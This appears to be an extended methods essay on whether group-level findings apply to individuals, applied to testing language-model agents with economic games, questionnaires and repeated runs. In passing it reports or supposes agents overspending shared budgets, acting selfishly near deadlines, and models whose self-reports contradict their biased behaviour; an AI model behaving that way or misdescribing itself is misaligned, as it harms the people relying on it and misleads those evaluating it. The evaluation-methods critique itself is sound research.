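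Across people, low mood and worry have an average correlation of .71, and some psychiatrists have cited this strong link as a reason to class depression and generalised anxiety together. Within people the average is .40, and individual values range from −.11 to .89. For patients at the bottom of that range, worry on a given day does not indicate low mood that day.

The right-hand column uses a single momentary score from each person, not a long-run average, so it mixes differences between people with changes within them. If changes within people lower the correlation between low mood and worry towards .40, the correlation between people's long-run averages must be higher than .71, which makes the gap even wider.

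Fisher and colleagues also found that average scores agreed for 14 of 15 variables. This is weak evidence of ergodicity, because the overall average of a table is the same whether one averages the rows or the columns first.

### How much larger is the variation within individuals?

The paper's best-known claim is that variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. The ratios actually compare standard deviations, the figures in brackets above, and range from 2.09 to 4, with an average of 2.84. Squaring them gives the ratios of variances, which go up to 16.

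The comparison has a more serious problem. Hamaker and Ryan (2019), in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, welcomed the study but thought this concern ill informed. Their title contains the objection. The standard deviation in the right-hand column describes how much a correlation calculated from a few dozen people moves from one occasion to another. Such a figure behaves like a standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For a correlation $r$ among $n$ people it is roughly

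$$SE(r) \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For low-arousal feelings, Fisher and colleagues had data from 58 people at each moment, and the average correlation was −.66. The formula gives .07, which matches the table. With 5,800 people it would give less than .01, and the ratio would rise from 3 to nearly 30 even if the individuals differed just as much.

The original team, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, responded in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* (2019), subtitled "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". The subtitle fairly describes what the smaller standard deviation measures, but the instability of a group's correlation over time still can't be used to judge how much its members differ from one another.

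The larger standard deviation, .23, is well above what chance would produce. Each person in the first dataset gave about 130 observations, so chance alone would spread their correlations around .47 with a standard deviation of about .07. Correcting for carry-over between measurements only lowers the actual figure to .22, so people do differ in how closely their low mood and loss of pleasure move together. "Four times larger" is a poor summary of this finding, but an average correlation can still be wrong for many individuals.

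### Sufficient but not necessary

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this condition is too strict. Data that are not ergodic can become so after a researcher controls for how individuals differ or change. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence, and they place real processes on a continuum between full ergodicity and none.

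The example of drinking and anxiety fits this description. Once a researcher subtracts each person's average, everyone shows the same fall in anxiety after a drink, so a result from one person holds for the next. The three invented models in the previous section also behave this way, because only their averages differ. Someone who had studied models A and B and knew only model C's averages could predict C's behaviour in every context.

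A researcher can also achieve conditional equivalence by design. In a randomised drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups do not otherwise differ systematically. If effects are stable over time, the difference in outcome then estimates the drug's average effect within a person. That average may not hold for a given patient, because a drug that helps two patients in three and harms the third can still beat a placebo. Research on AI can avoid this limit. A laboratory can run the same model many times with a deadline and many times without one, and measure the deadline's effect on that particular model.

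The team answered this letter too, in *Reply to Adolf and Fried* (Medaglia, Jeronimus and Fisher, 2019), whose subtitle includes both "conditional equivalence" and "imperatives for person-level science". The two sides agreed on much from the start. The original paper had already described a continuum, and Adolf and Fried accepted that unconditional ergodicity is the exception in psychological data.

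In practice, it is hard to know which differences to control for. Adolf and Fried say that this depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span. In the drinking example, one adjustment is enough. In the schoolchildren example, a researcher would first need repeated observations of individual children to discover that there are two kinds of child. Conditional equivalence therefore reduces the need for data on individuals but does not remove it.

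Borsboom and Haslbeck argue that data on differences between people can rule out some theories of what happens within a person, though it can't give a value for any one individual. Scientists learned largely by comparing people that smoking causes cancer, even though the cause operates inside each smoker. Similarly, comparing many models might suggest that a certain kind of training makes agents selfish near deadlines, and a laboratory could then test that hypothesis on one model.

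### Asking Mr Brown again

Test theory has included the idea of studying one individual by endless repetition since at least the 1960s. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out the theory's standard form in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), using a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks again. Mr Brown is not sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many repetitions, the share of favourable answers is his probability of giving one.

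Lord and Novick called the distribution of one person's answers under such repetition a propensity distribution, and they defined the person's true score as its mean:

$$X_i = \tau_i + e_i, \qquad \tau_i = E(X_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is the score of person $i$ on one repetition, $\tau_i$ is the true score, and $e_i$ is the error, which averages zero by definition. The definition does not involve other people. Mr Brown's true score is the average of what he would answer under these conditions, not a hidden opinion that he fails to express.

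Measurement error is defined for one individual, as the variation in that person's answers if a test could be repeated with no memory of earlier attempts. Because nobody can erase those memories, psychologists usually estimate the size of the error from a population, by giving many people two similar tests and checking how well the two sets of scores agree. This yields one typical error for everybody, although someone with a firm opinion would hardly vary and someone undecided would vary a great deal.

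With a language model, the thought experiment can be carried out routinely, because each run starts without memory of earlier ones. Repeated runs let us estimate each model's error as well as its true score. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, showed no variation in one part of Alexander and Kling's experiment, where its votes were unanimous.

A true score is an average, so it may describe few of the cases it averages over, as with o1-mini's average contribution. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) illustrate this with a famous crowd that guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was right, but individual guesses ranged from under 1,000 pounds to over 1,400, and only one person guessed the correct weight of 1,197 pounds.

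### What a restart secures

Within one fixed context, restarted runs meet both of Molenaar's conditions, because the parameters stay the same and no run carries over into the next. A thousand copies of a model run side by side therefore follow the same distribution as one copy restarted a thousand times. Restarting prevents the carry-over between measurements that Fisher and colleagues had to remove statistically, and could not always remove with one correction.

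This holds only if the sampling settings, the surrounding software and any hidden instructions also stay the same. A laboratory that has the parameter files can keep these fixed itself, but a customer who uses the model over the internet depends on the provider to do so.

Restarting a model does not guarantee that it will behave the same way in other contexts. A change in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model), the tools or the users can change the model's propensity distribution and its true score. These change all the time in live use, so a model's behaviour can be non-stationary even when its parameters are frozen. Suppose an agent spends fairly in 90 per cent of runs in quiet periods and in 40 per cent near a deadline. If the share of its work that falls near deadlines grows from a tenth to a half, its overall rate of fair spending drops from 85 to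 65 per cent, although the model has not changed.

Consistent results across reruns of one model do not show that other models behave the same way. Kocielnik and colleagues found a positive correlation within one Claude model and a negative correlation within another, so reruns of one would have given a very precise but very misleading forecast for the other.

The conditions can also fail inside a single run, because an agent that works for hours can see a growing record of its own actions. Suppose that in every run of a public goods game, an agent contributes 20 tokens in the first round and 4 fewer in each later round. A researcher who restarts it after one round will always observe 20, but its average over five rounds is 12 and its last contribution is 4. More restarts would only make the researcher more confident in a figure that applies to the first round. An agent that keeps notes between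 sessions is even harder to study with restarts because, like a Mr Brown who keeps a diary, it carries a record of earlier sessions into later ones.

Restarting a model does not erase what it learned in training. If descriptions of the public goods game in the training data affect how the model plays, they affect every run, so averaging over runs does not remove the effect.

### One offender and the rate for a group

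Forensic psychologists have argued heatedly about this. Some courts and clinics use actuarial instruments, which score an offender on facts such as age and past offences and place him in a group with a recorded rate of reoffending. In *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (2007), Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the group rates in two of these instruments, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and Static-99, and then for individuals, by setting the sample size to one. The intervals for individuals were so wide that Hart and his colleagues considered the estimates virtually meaningless. They recommended using the instruments with great caution or not at all.

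An invented group shows how this works. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in a risk group reoffended. Wilson's formula, which Hart and colleagues used, gives the interval

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of observations and $z = 1.96$. With $n = 100$ the interval runs from 31 to 50 per cent. With $n = 1$ it runs from 4 to 92 per cent.

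In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), the statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid rejected the argument as seriously mistaken and noted that it would seem to apply to statistical risk prediction quite broadly. Substituting $n = 1$ is hard to defend. A confidence interval describes how precisely a number of observed outcomes lets us estimate a rate. The 40 per cent comes from 100 people, and a sample of one could only give 0 or 100 per cent. The interval from 4 to 92 per cent would be just as wide if the 40 per cent came from a million cases, so its width doesn't measure how much anyone knows.

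A better argument for doubting the group rate is that the members of a group may have very different risks. *Ecological fallacy*, an article on research methods, gives the example of a survey in which 1 per cent of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. A few teenagers may have frequent attacks and most none at all, so the survey doesn't show that each teenager has a 1 per cent chance of an attack in any two weeks.

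With only one outcome per person, the data cannot show whether everyone in a group has the same risk. Let $\pi_i$ be the risk that person $i$ reoffends and $p$ the average risk. The variance of the outcomes is $p(1-p)$ whether every $\pi_i$ is 0.4 or 40 per cent of the group have $\pi_i = 1$ and the rest have $\pi_i = 0$. A defender of the instruments can reply that 40 per cent is still the best estimate for someone about whom we know only the group, and that using it for many such people will predict about the right number of reoffenders. Doctors reason in the same way about a drug that has a side effect in 1 patient in 100, an example from *On Individual Risk* (P. Dawid, 2016). It is less clear what the 1 in 100 means for a particular patient, because that patient's future happens only once.

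A model's behaviour in a fixed context can happen as often as a researcher likes. Two runs per model are already enough to reveal what one outcome per person hides, because across a group of models

$$P(\text{both runs fail}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)$$

When each model is run twice and the average failure rate is 40 per cent, both runs will fail in 16 per cent of models if all have the same risk, but in 40 per cent if some models always fail and the rest never do.

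Running one model repeatedly measures that model's own risk. If it overspends in 40 of 100 runs, Wilson's formula again gives an interval of 31 to 50 per cent, but $n$ is now the number of runs of this one model. With a single run, the interval is 21 to 100 per cent if the model overspends and 0 to 79 per cent if it does not.

Imrey and Dawid's side of the technical dispute therefore still holds when the individual can be rerun. Precision depends on the number of relevant observations, so an estimate for one individual can be precise. A group rate may still not fit a particular member, but a laboratory can test that in an afternoon. The conclusion that estimates for individuals are bound to be meaningless does not hold in this case.

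Even after many reruns, an agent's next outcome is uncertain. An agent with a known failure rate of 40 per cent may or may not fail on its next run, and one that has run 300 times without failing could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a firm that runs the agent thousands of times a day could see dozens of failures daily.

The old dispute about applying group findings to individuals also arises with contexts. The hundred runs took place in a test context, but the supervisor wants to know about a live job with its own partners, budget and deadline. Here the job is the individual and the tested contexts are the group. A laboratory can simulate the job and rerun the simulation, but it cannot repeat the real job a hundred times with the same customer under the same conditions.

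## Prediction across models: from economic games to teamwork

A buyer choosing among models can rely on a correlation across models even if it doesn't hold within any single model. Kumar and colleagues looked for such a correlation across 41 models. They compared each model's play in six economic games with the scientific reports that teams of agents built on that model wrote under a shared budget.

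### Six games and a science project

The 41 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They belong to twelve families, such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. In the standard version of each game, ten copies of one model play in two groups of five, and the researchers run the game 50 times per model.

In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If all ten choose 10, each earns 10. If one of them chooses 0 instead, the other nine lose 10 each. In the common-pool game, each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the experimenter triples what is left and divides it equally among the players. A token left in the pool is worth 3 to the players together but only 0.3 to the player who left it. A variant lets players pay to punish members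 of their own group who take too much.

The O-Ring game takes its name from the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Each player takes up to 10 units from a pool of 200 and uses them to do its job. If $w_i$ is the amount player $i$ takes, a group of five produces

$$P = 1000 \times \frac{\text{units left in the pool}}{200} \times \prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{w_i}{10}$$

Each player loses 1 for every unit it takes and gains 20 if both groups produce at least 50. If everyone takes 5 units, each group produces 23 and the project fails. If everyone takes 6, each group produces 54 and each player earns 14. If everyone takes 10, the project also succeeds, but each player earns only 10.

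In the collective-risk game, the players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. In the last game, a public goods game, a player can give tokens to its own group or to a pool that both groups share.

Four teams of two or three agents do the scientific work in sequence. The first describes a dataset, the second builds a statistical model, the third evaluates it and the fourth writes the report. The teams share a budget of $0.50 to $10, which they spend on the text they read and write. The researchers varied the subject, the size of the budget, how much of the budget the agents could see, the size of the teams and the prompt. They sampled 3,473 combinations of model and condition, about 85 per model, and ran each about five times. An AI judge then scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality (mainly sound methods and specific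 results) and completeness.

### What the games predicted

For each outcome, the researchers fitted a regression of this form:

$$y_{ik} = \alpha + \sum_{g=1}^{6}\beta_g\,\theta_{ig} + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\delta_j\,b_{ij} + \gamma^{\top}x_k + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is the score of model $i$ in condition $k$, $\theta_{ig}$ is the model's score in game $g$, $b_{ij}$ are five measures of its capability, and $x_k$ describes the condition. The coefficient $\beta_g$ is the difference in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the game score, among models that are alike on everything else in the equation. Brackets in the table mark estimates whose 95 per cent interval includes zero.

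| Characteristic of the model | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: effort | +.019 | −.039 | −.096 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +.002 | +.013 | −.023 |
| O-Ring: units taken | −.023 | −.162 | −.232 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | −.065 | +.651 | (+.043) |
| Common pool with punishment: tokens taken | +.020 | −.520 | +.311 |
| Public goods: given to own group | −.052 | +.151 | −.268 |
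| Following instructions (IFEval) | +.005 | +.084 | +.057 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +.014 | −.094 | −.154 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | (+.001) | +.020 | +.109 |
| Size (logarithm) | (+.004) | +.045 | +.081 |
| "Thinking" version | −.016 | (−.001) | −.037 |

The intervals for the collective-risk game are narrower than a standardised predictor would give with this much data, so the game's figures may be on a different scale from the others.

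Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts how well its teams perform, but the table offers little support for a single cooperative disposition that makes teams better. Only the O-Ring game has coefficients of the same sign for all three outcomes. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. In the public goods game, the standard test of cooperation, models that gave more to their own group wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that took more from the common pool, which is the selfish choice, wrote higher-quality reports.

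Even the O-Ring result is hard to interpret. The coefficient for accuracy corresponds to roughly a tenth of a step on the judge's five-point scale, and the one for completeness to roughly one whole step. The paper describes the result in one place as a benefit of conserving resources and in another as a penalty for withdrawing from joint production. The score counts the units a player takes from the pool, which in this game are the player's investment in the team's output. Taking 6 gives the best result, taking 10 is wasteful, and taking 2 ruins the project. With a linear coefficient, a fall from 6 to 2 counts as the same improvement as a fall from 10 to 6.

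A high O-Ring score may also mean that a model did not understand the game. Some small models chose numbers close to 10 whatever the rules. Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B took between 9.5 and 10 tokens from the common pool, put in almost the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, and contributed about 9 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where 1 from each player would have been enough. Such a model looks very selfish in one game and very generous in another, and it would probably write poor reports for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The five benchmark scores used to measure capability should remove some of this influence, but probably not all of it.

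Most teams probably had enough money in their shared budget. At the prices the researchers charged, a run with the median amounts of input and output text costs about 15 cents, and the smallest budget was 50 cents. Only two of the 41 models spent more than 50 cents in their average run. This would explain why budget size had no credible effect on any outcome. It also means the work seldom posed the dilemma that the games represent, so the O-Ring coefficient is unlikely to mean that restraint kept teams from running out of money.

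The three outcomes describe the team's product, and a good report doesn't show that the agents cooperated. The study's closest measure of cooperative conduct is its analysis of what agents wrote to their teammates. Kumar and colleagues counted expressions of nine cooperative and self-interested themes, such as deferring to a colleague or claiming credit, and tested whether their frequency depended on how close a model played to the social optimum. For this analysis they averaged over all of a model's runs, so each data point was a model. No theme was significantly related to game play after correction for multiple tests, although deference came close ($p = .053$).

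The numbers in the table measure what each game adds to the prediction from five other games and five measures of capability, so none of them is a validity coefficient as personnel research uses the term. A buyer who wants to run a single game needs that game's plain correlation with the outcome across the 41 models, which could differ from these coefficients in size and even in sign.

### Forty-one models, not 3,473 tests

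The intervals around these coefficients are very narrow. The one for O-Ring and quality runs from −.176 to −.148. Kumar and colleagues point out that game scores are constant within a model, so their key predictors vary only between models. They therefore claim a predictive association and not a causal effect. But in their regression they still count 3,473 records as if each were a separate test of the games.

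The equation has no model-level intercept $u_i$, which would allow all the records of model $i$ to lie together above or below what its game scores and benchmarks predict. The researchers' analysis of game play includes intercepts for models and families, but their equation for the science work has only the residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$, and the full results in the appendix list no other source of variation. They call the analysis hierarchical, but the hierarchy is in how they estimate the game scores.

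Suppose Phi-4, one of the 41 models, has trouble with the software tools and therefore writes thin reports in most of its 135 conditions. Without $u_i$, the regression counts each thin report as separate evidence that game scores like Phi-4's predict thin reports, even though these reports all have the same cause and come from one model.

The size of the error depends on how similar the records of one model are. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that remains after the predictors have done their work, and let the ICC be the share of it that lies between models. The average of $m$ records from one model then has the variance

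$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\times ICC\bigr]$$

If the records were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is called the design effect. When a predictor is constant within each model, the effective sample size is therefore the actual sample size divided by the design effect, and standard errors grow by the square root of the design effect.

With 85 records per model and an ICC of .10, the design effect is $1 + 84 \times .10 = 9.4$, so the 3,473 records carry as much information about the games as 369 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 3.1 times as wide. With an ICC of .30, the design effect is 26.2, the records are equivalent to 133 independent ones, and the intervals should be 5.1 times as wide. If all the remaining variance lay between models, the records would be equivalent to 41 independent ones.

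Applying these factors to the published intervals gives a rough idea of which results are safe.

| Coefficient | Published interval | If ICC = .10 | If ICC = .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Ring, accuracy | −.028 to −.017 | −.040 to −.006 | −.051 to +.005 |
| O-Ring, quality | −.176 to −.148 | −.205 to −.119 | −.234 to −.090 |
| O-Ring, completeness | −.254 to −.210 | −.299 to −.165 | −.345 to −.119 |
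| Weakest-link, accuracy | +.008 to +.030 | −.015 to +.053 | −.037 to +.075 |
| Weakest-link, quality | −.065 to −.013 | −.119 to +.041 | −.172 to +.094 |
| Weakest-link, completeness | −.146 to −.045 | −.251 to +.059 | −.354 to +.162 |

The O-Ring results for quality and completeness hold under both assumptions. None of the three weakest-link results holds even with an ICC of .10, including the finding that models which coordinate on high effort write more accurate reports. The true ICC could be lower than .10, but several values reported for other tasks are well above it. The records are also unevenly spread across models, from 6 conditions for one Gemma 4 model to 179 for one Granite model. Allowing for this raises the two design effects to about 12 and 35.

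A random intercept for each model would fix this, because it treats the 41 models as a sample from a wider population and gives intervals that reflect the number of models. A fixed intercept for each model would not work because it would absorb every difference between models, leaving none that could be predicted from the games. Kumar and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can refit the equation.

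The equation also has eleven predictors that vary only between models, a problem that a random intercept would not solve. With 41 models, this leaves 29 degrees of freedom. Eleven columns of random numbers would on average account for $11/40$, or 27.5 per cent, of the variance in the 41 models' averages. Testing each model under more conditions would not lower that figure. It would help to fit the equation on some models and test its predictions on the others, ideally holding out whole families, since models in a family share much of their training.

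### Two versions of one game

The two common-pool games have the largest coefficients in the table. A model that takes one standard deviation more in the plain game is predicted to gain .651 in quality, almost two-thirds of the scale. If it also takes one standard deviation more in the version with punishment, the predicted gain falls by .520. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that a model's response to the threat of punishment matters, rather than how much it takes.

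This could be right, but regressions often produce large coefficients of opposite sign when two predictors measure nearly the same thing. Both scores record how many tokens a model takes from the same kind of pool. If $x_1$ is the score in the plain game and $x_2$ the score with punishment, we can rewrite their joint contribution as

$$.651\,x_1 - .520\,x_2 = .131\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) + .586\,(x_1-x_2)$$

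The first term measures how much a model takes in general, and its coefficient is modest. The second measures the difference between two similar scores. If one model scores 1.0 in the plain game and 0.8 with punishment, and another has the two scores reversed, the equation predicts a quality gap of .23 between them, about a step on the judge's scale, from score differences of a fifth of a standard deviation.

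The researchers' own check suggests that the data do not determine the second term well. Their main analysis estimates each model's game scores and the regression together, so the quality of a model's reports can influence the estimate of how it plays, and the predictor is partly fitted to the criterion. To see whether this mattered, they estimated the game scores from the games alone and then ran the regression. The two coefficients shrank from +.651 and −.520 to +.418 and −.261. Their sum changed little, from .131 to .157, but the difference between them fell by 42 per cent.

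Kumar and colleagues regard the two analyses as consistent because most coefficients keep their sign and remain credible. This is fair for O-Ring, where the new values are −.022, −.129 and −.214. The claim about sensitivity to punishment needs a new test, using the change in a model's behaviour between the two games as a single predictor on models outside this study.

Overlap among predictors also affects the capability measures. The MMLU-Pro coefficients are negative, which is odd because it implies that models with more knowledge write less complete reports. The researchers attribute this to MMLU-Pro's overlap with size and game scores. They dropped another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, because it correlated .87 with MMLU-Pro, but kept both versions of the common-pool game.

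The main argument for using games is that they save time. One round of all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run. Stable scores need about 20 repetitions, so a complete profile takes half an hour, or about as long as three science runs. A buyer with one project could spend that half hour watching each candidate do the actual work, and research on human workers suggests that a sample of the job is often the better predictor. A profile saves time when the buyer can reuse it for many kinds of work, but justifying that reuse would require evidence from more than one kind.

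### A prompt that changed the games but hardly the work

The same study contains an experiment within models. In some runs, the researchers added a theory-of-mind prompt, which asks an agent to consider what the other agents believe and intend. Only the model's instructions change, so differences in size, training or general ability cannot explain the effect.

In the games, the theory-of-mind prompt moved play towards the social optimum by .035 (95 per cent interval .030 to .040) on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is fully selfish play. Neither a prompt to reason step by step nor a rewording of the instructions had a credible effect. In the science work, the theory-of-mind prompt changed accuracy by +.002 and quality by −.001, and both intervals include zero. Completeness rose by .023 (interval .009 to .038). The researchers also compared 1,159 runs that matched in everything but the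 prompt, and found no significant change in how often teams passed work to one another.

A change that made models more cooperative in games did not make their reports more accurate or better. This is expected if game scores correlate with the quality of a model's work but cooperativeness doesn't cause that quality. A buyer could still use the scores to choose among models, but a developer who trained or prompted a model to play more generously would have no reason to expect better work from it.

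The experiment is too weak to establish this. A shift of .035 is 3.5 per cent of the distance between selfish and optimal play. In the common-pool game, that would be a third of a token out of ten. The unexplained spread from game to game was more than six times as large as the shift, so the researchers could detect the shift only because they had 89,475 simulated games.

The O-Ring coefficients suggest that such a shift could have little effect. Suppose the prompt reduced the units a model takes by a tenth of the standard deviation between models, and that these coefficients described cause and effect. Accuracy would then rise by .002, quality by .016 and completeness by .023. The accuracy and completeness figures match what the researchers observed, but the match means little because the tenth is an assumption. For accuracy, the interval from −.001 to +.006 includes both the predicted effect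 and no effect. Only the quality result counts against the prediction, because its interval, from −.008 to +.007, excludes .016. But the prompt presumably also changed play in the other five games, whose coefficients for quality differ in sign.

A stronger test would need an instruction that changes play much more, for example from taking 9 tokens to taking 3, a budget small enough for restraint to matter, and the same mix of prompts for every model. Kumar and colleagues ran fewer conditions with the theory-of-mind prompt to save computing time, and without a model-level intercept, any imbalance in prompts between models could bias the prompt's estimated effect.

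### Questionnaires that run against behaviour

Questionnaires have a worse record than games. Jung and colleagues found negative correlations, ranging from weak to strong, between questionnaire scores and behaviour for sexism and racism. With only 16 models, a rank correlation must be at least about .50 in either direction to differ significantly from zero on a conventional test.

Chance variation between runs cannot explain the negative results. In the sexism task, a model's score compares how often gender-stereotyped words appear in reference letters for men and for women, and 1 means no stereotyping. The models' averages ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, and repeated runs of one model typically differed by less than .10. About 80 per cent of the variance in these averages therefore reflects stable differences between models. Random error in the scores would in any case pull a correlation towards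 zero rather than systematically reverse it.

Model size is a more likely explanation, at least for racism. In the task, models recommended housing, and the score measures how much better the neighbourhoods suggested to white users were than those suggested to Black users. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rises from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 1.83 at 14 billion, 2.66 at 32 billion and 3.21 at 72 billion. Jung and colleagues report that larger models within a family tended to show more racial bias in the task but give less racist answers to the questionnaire. These opposite trends are enough to produce a negative correlation across models, even if answers and behaviour are unrelated among models of the same size. The warning to buyers still applies, because the models they choose between differ in size.

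The scores also depend on the order of the answer options. When the researchers reversed it, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism one. Models with higher sexism scores still tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of about .5, similar to that found in people. Agreement between two questionnaires is therefore poor evidence that either predicts behaviour. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

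Jung and colleagues say they treat each model as an individual, but they test validity by correlating across models. Such a correlation can show that questionnaires rank models badly, but not whether a particular model's answers describe that model, which depends on absolute levels rather than ranks. All 16 models wrote stereotyped letters and recommended better neighbourhoods to white users, although the difference in neighbourhoods was close to zero for the smallest Gemma model. If a model rejects every sexist statement but still writes stereotyped letters, its answers misdescribe it regardless of its rank.

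### Comparing traits inside one model

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaire results with behaviour separately for each of eight open-weight models. They used standard questionnaires to rank ten values, such as power and benevolence, and five personality traits by how strongly each model endorsed them. They then made a second ranking from the probabilities the model assigned to 520 prepared replies to real users' questions. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values and traits each reply expresses.

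Two questionnaires on the same values gave similar rankings within a model, with an average correlation of .74. These two questionnaires correlated with the probability of replies at .31 and .28, and the two personality questionnaires did so at .26 and .11. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the replies and the questionnaires measure something in common.

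Each data point in these correlations is a type of behaviour. A correlation of .31 means that the values a model claims most strongly tend slightly to be the ones its likely replies express most strongly. It doesn't show which of two models is more benevolent, or in which contexts a model will be benevolent. Part of the correlation may not be specific to the model, because if every model ranks benevolence high and power low on both measures, each will show a positive correlation. With only five traits, the results for single models are also very unstable. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation was .90 with a 44-item personality questionnaire and .05 with a 10-item version of it.

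In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a model reports about itself and what it decides. They wrote 11 short decision tasks, such as dividing points or naming a price, and kept only those that correlated with the matching personality scores in people, with correlations of .21 to .54. For 14 models, they squared the difference between self-report and behaviour on each of five traits and averaged the results. The gap was .445 for people. Among the Qwen3 models, it was .234 for the 8-billion-parameter model, .849 for the 32-billion and 1.541 for the 235-billion.

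This kind of gap can't replace a correlation. If every model behaved one point less agreeably than it claimed, the gap would be 1 for all of them, but the questionnaire would still rank them perfectly by how agreeably they behaved. A small gap can also be uninformative. The smallest Qwen3 model had a gap of only .189, but Yang and colleagues warn that this model just gave answers near the middle of the scale on both measures.

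Giving a questionnaire to many models is easy. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families to find out whether it suits language models. Observing how that many models behave at work would be much harder, so the number of models in a validity study usually depends on the criterion rather than the test.

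## Few comparable models: restricted range, wide intervals and shared origins

Validity studies that include real work usually cover few models. A buyer's shortlist is even shorter, and the models on it tend to be similar because weak ones drop out early. Among such models, a test that predicts later behaviour well across the whole market may correlate with it only weakly, or even in the opposite direction.

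### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

Suppose that contributions in the public goods game correlate with conduct in shared-budget work at $R = .60$ across a wide range of models, but a laboratory studies only the models with high contributions. Let $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ be the standard deviations of game and work scores across the full range. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of game scores among the models studied, divided by $\sigma_x$, and suppose that $u = .40$.

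Across the full range, the line that best predicts work scores from game scores has the slope $b = R\sigma_y/\sigma_x$. Models scatter around this line with variance $\sigma_y^2(1-R^2)$, the part of the variance in work scores that the game does not account for. If the laboratory chooses models by their game scores alone, and the slope and scatter are the same everywhere along the line, its choice changes neither of them. The variance of work scores among the chosen models is then

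$$b^2u^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2(1-R^2)=\sigma_y^2\,\bigl[1+R^2(u^2-1)\bigr]$$

A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of the predictor, divided by the standard deviation of the criterion. Among the chosen models it is therefore

$$r=\frac{b\,u\,\sigma_x}{\sigma_y\sqrt{1+R^2(u^2-1)}}=\frac{R\,u}{\sqrt{1+R^2(u^2-1)}}$$

With $R = .60$ and $u = .40$ this gives

$$r=\frac{.60\times .40}{\sqrt{1+.36\times(.16-1)}}=\frac{.24}{.835}=.29$$

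In absolute terms, the game predicts work scores as well as before. Each extra token in the game goes with the same improvement at work, and the typical forecast error is unchanged. But the models now differ less, so the game accounts for 8 per cent of the variance in their work scores instead of 36 per cent. The standard deviation of the work scores also falls to 84 per cent of its former size. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on the subject, points out that this narrowing happens whenever the two measures are correlated.

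| Spread of game scores relative to the full population ($u$) | Correlation with work scores |
|---|---|
| 1.50 | .75 |
| 1.00 | .60 |
| .80 | .51 |
| .60 | .41 |
| .40 | .29 |
| .20 | .15 |

The first row shows the opposite problem. If a study includes models that no buyer would consider, its scores are more spread out than those on a real shortlist, and its correlation will be too high for the buyer's purpose. Few buyers choose among models as different in size as the 41 that Kumar and colleagues compared, so even if that study's correlation had no other flaws, it would probably overstate how well the games predict behaviour among the models on a buyer's shortlist.

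### Correcting for a narrow range

Researchers can also solve the formula for $R$ and estimate the correlation in the full population from the one they observed. With $U = 1/u$,

$$R=\frac{r\,U}{\sqrt{1+r^2(U^2-1)}}$$

Correcting an observed correlation of .29 with a $U$ of 2.5 recovers the .60. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, list the conditions this correction requires. The relation must be a straight line with equal scatter throughout, and selection must depend on the test score alone. The researcher must also know how widely scores vary in the full population.

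Game scores could easily violate the first condition. Suppose conduct at work improves as contributions rise to 10 tokens and then levels off. Among models that contribute more than 10, the correlation is zero, and the correction leaves it at zero however strong the relation is across all models. The method has a mixed record even with exam scores. Novick and Thayer (1969), in *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Pearson Selection Formulas*, concluded that such corrections are unsatisfactory even when selection is moderate.

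Selection seldom depends on one score either. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes the usual sample as people an organisation chose partly by their test scores and who then stayed long enough to be assessed. Models also must stay on the market long enough for a laboratory to study their work, and developers withdraw them for reasons unrelated to any game.

### How personnel research over-corrected

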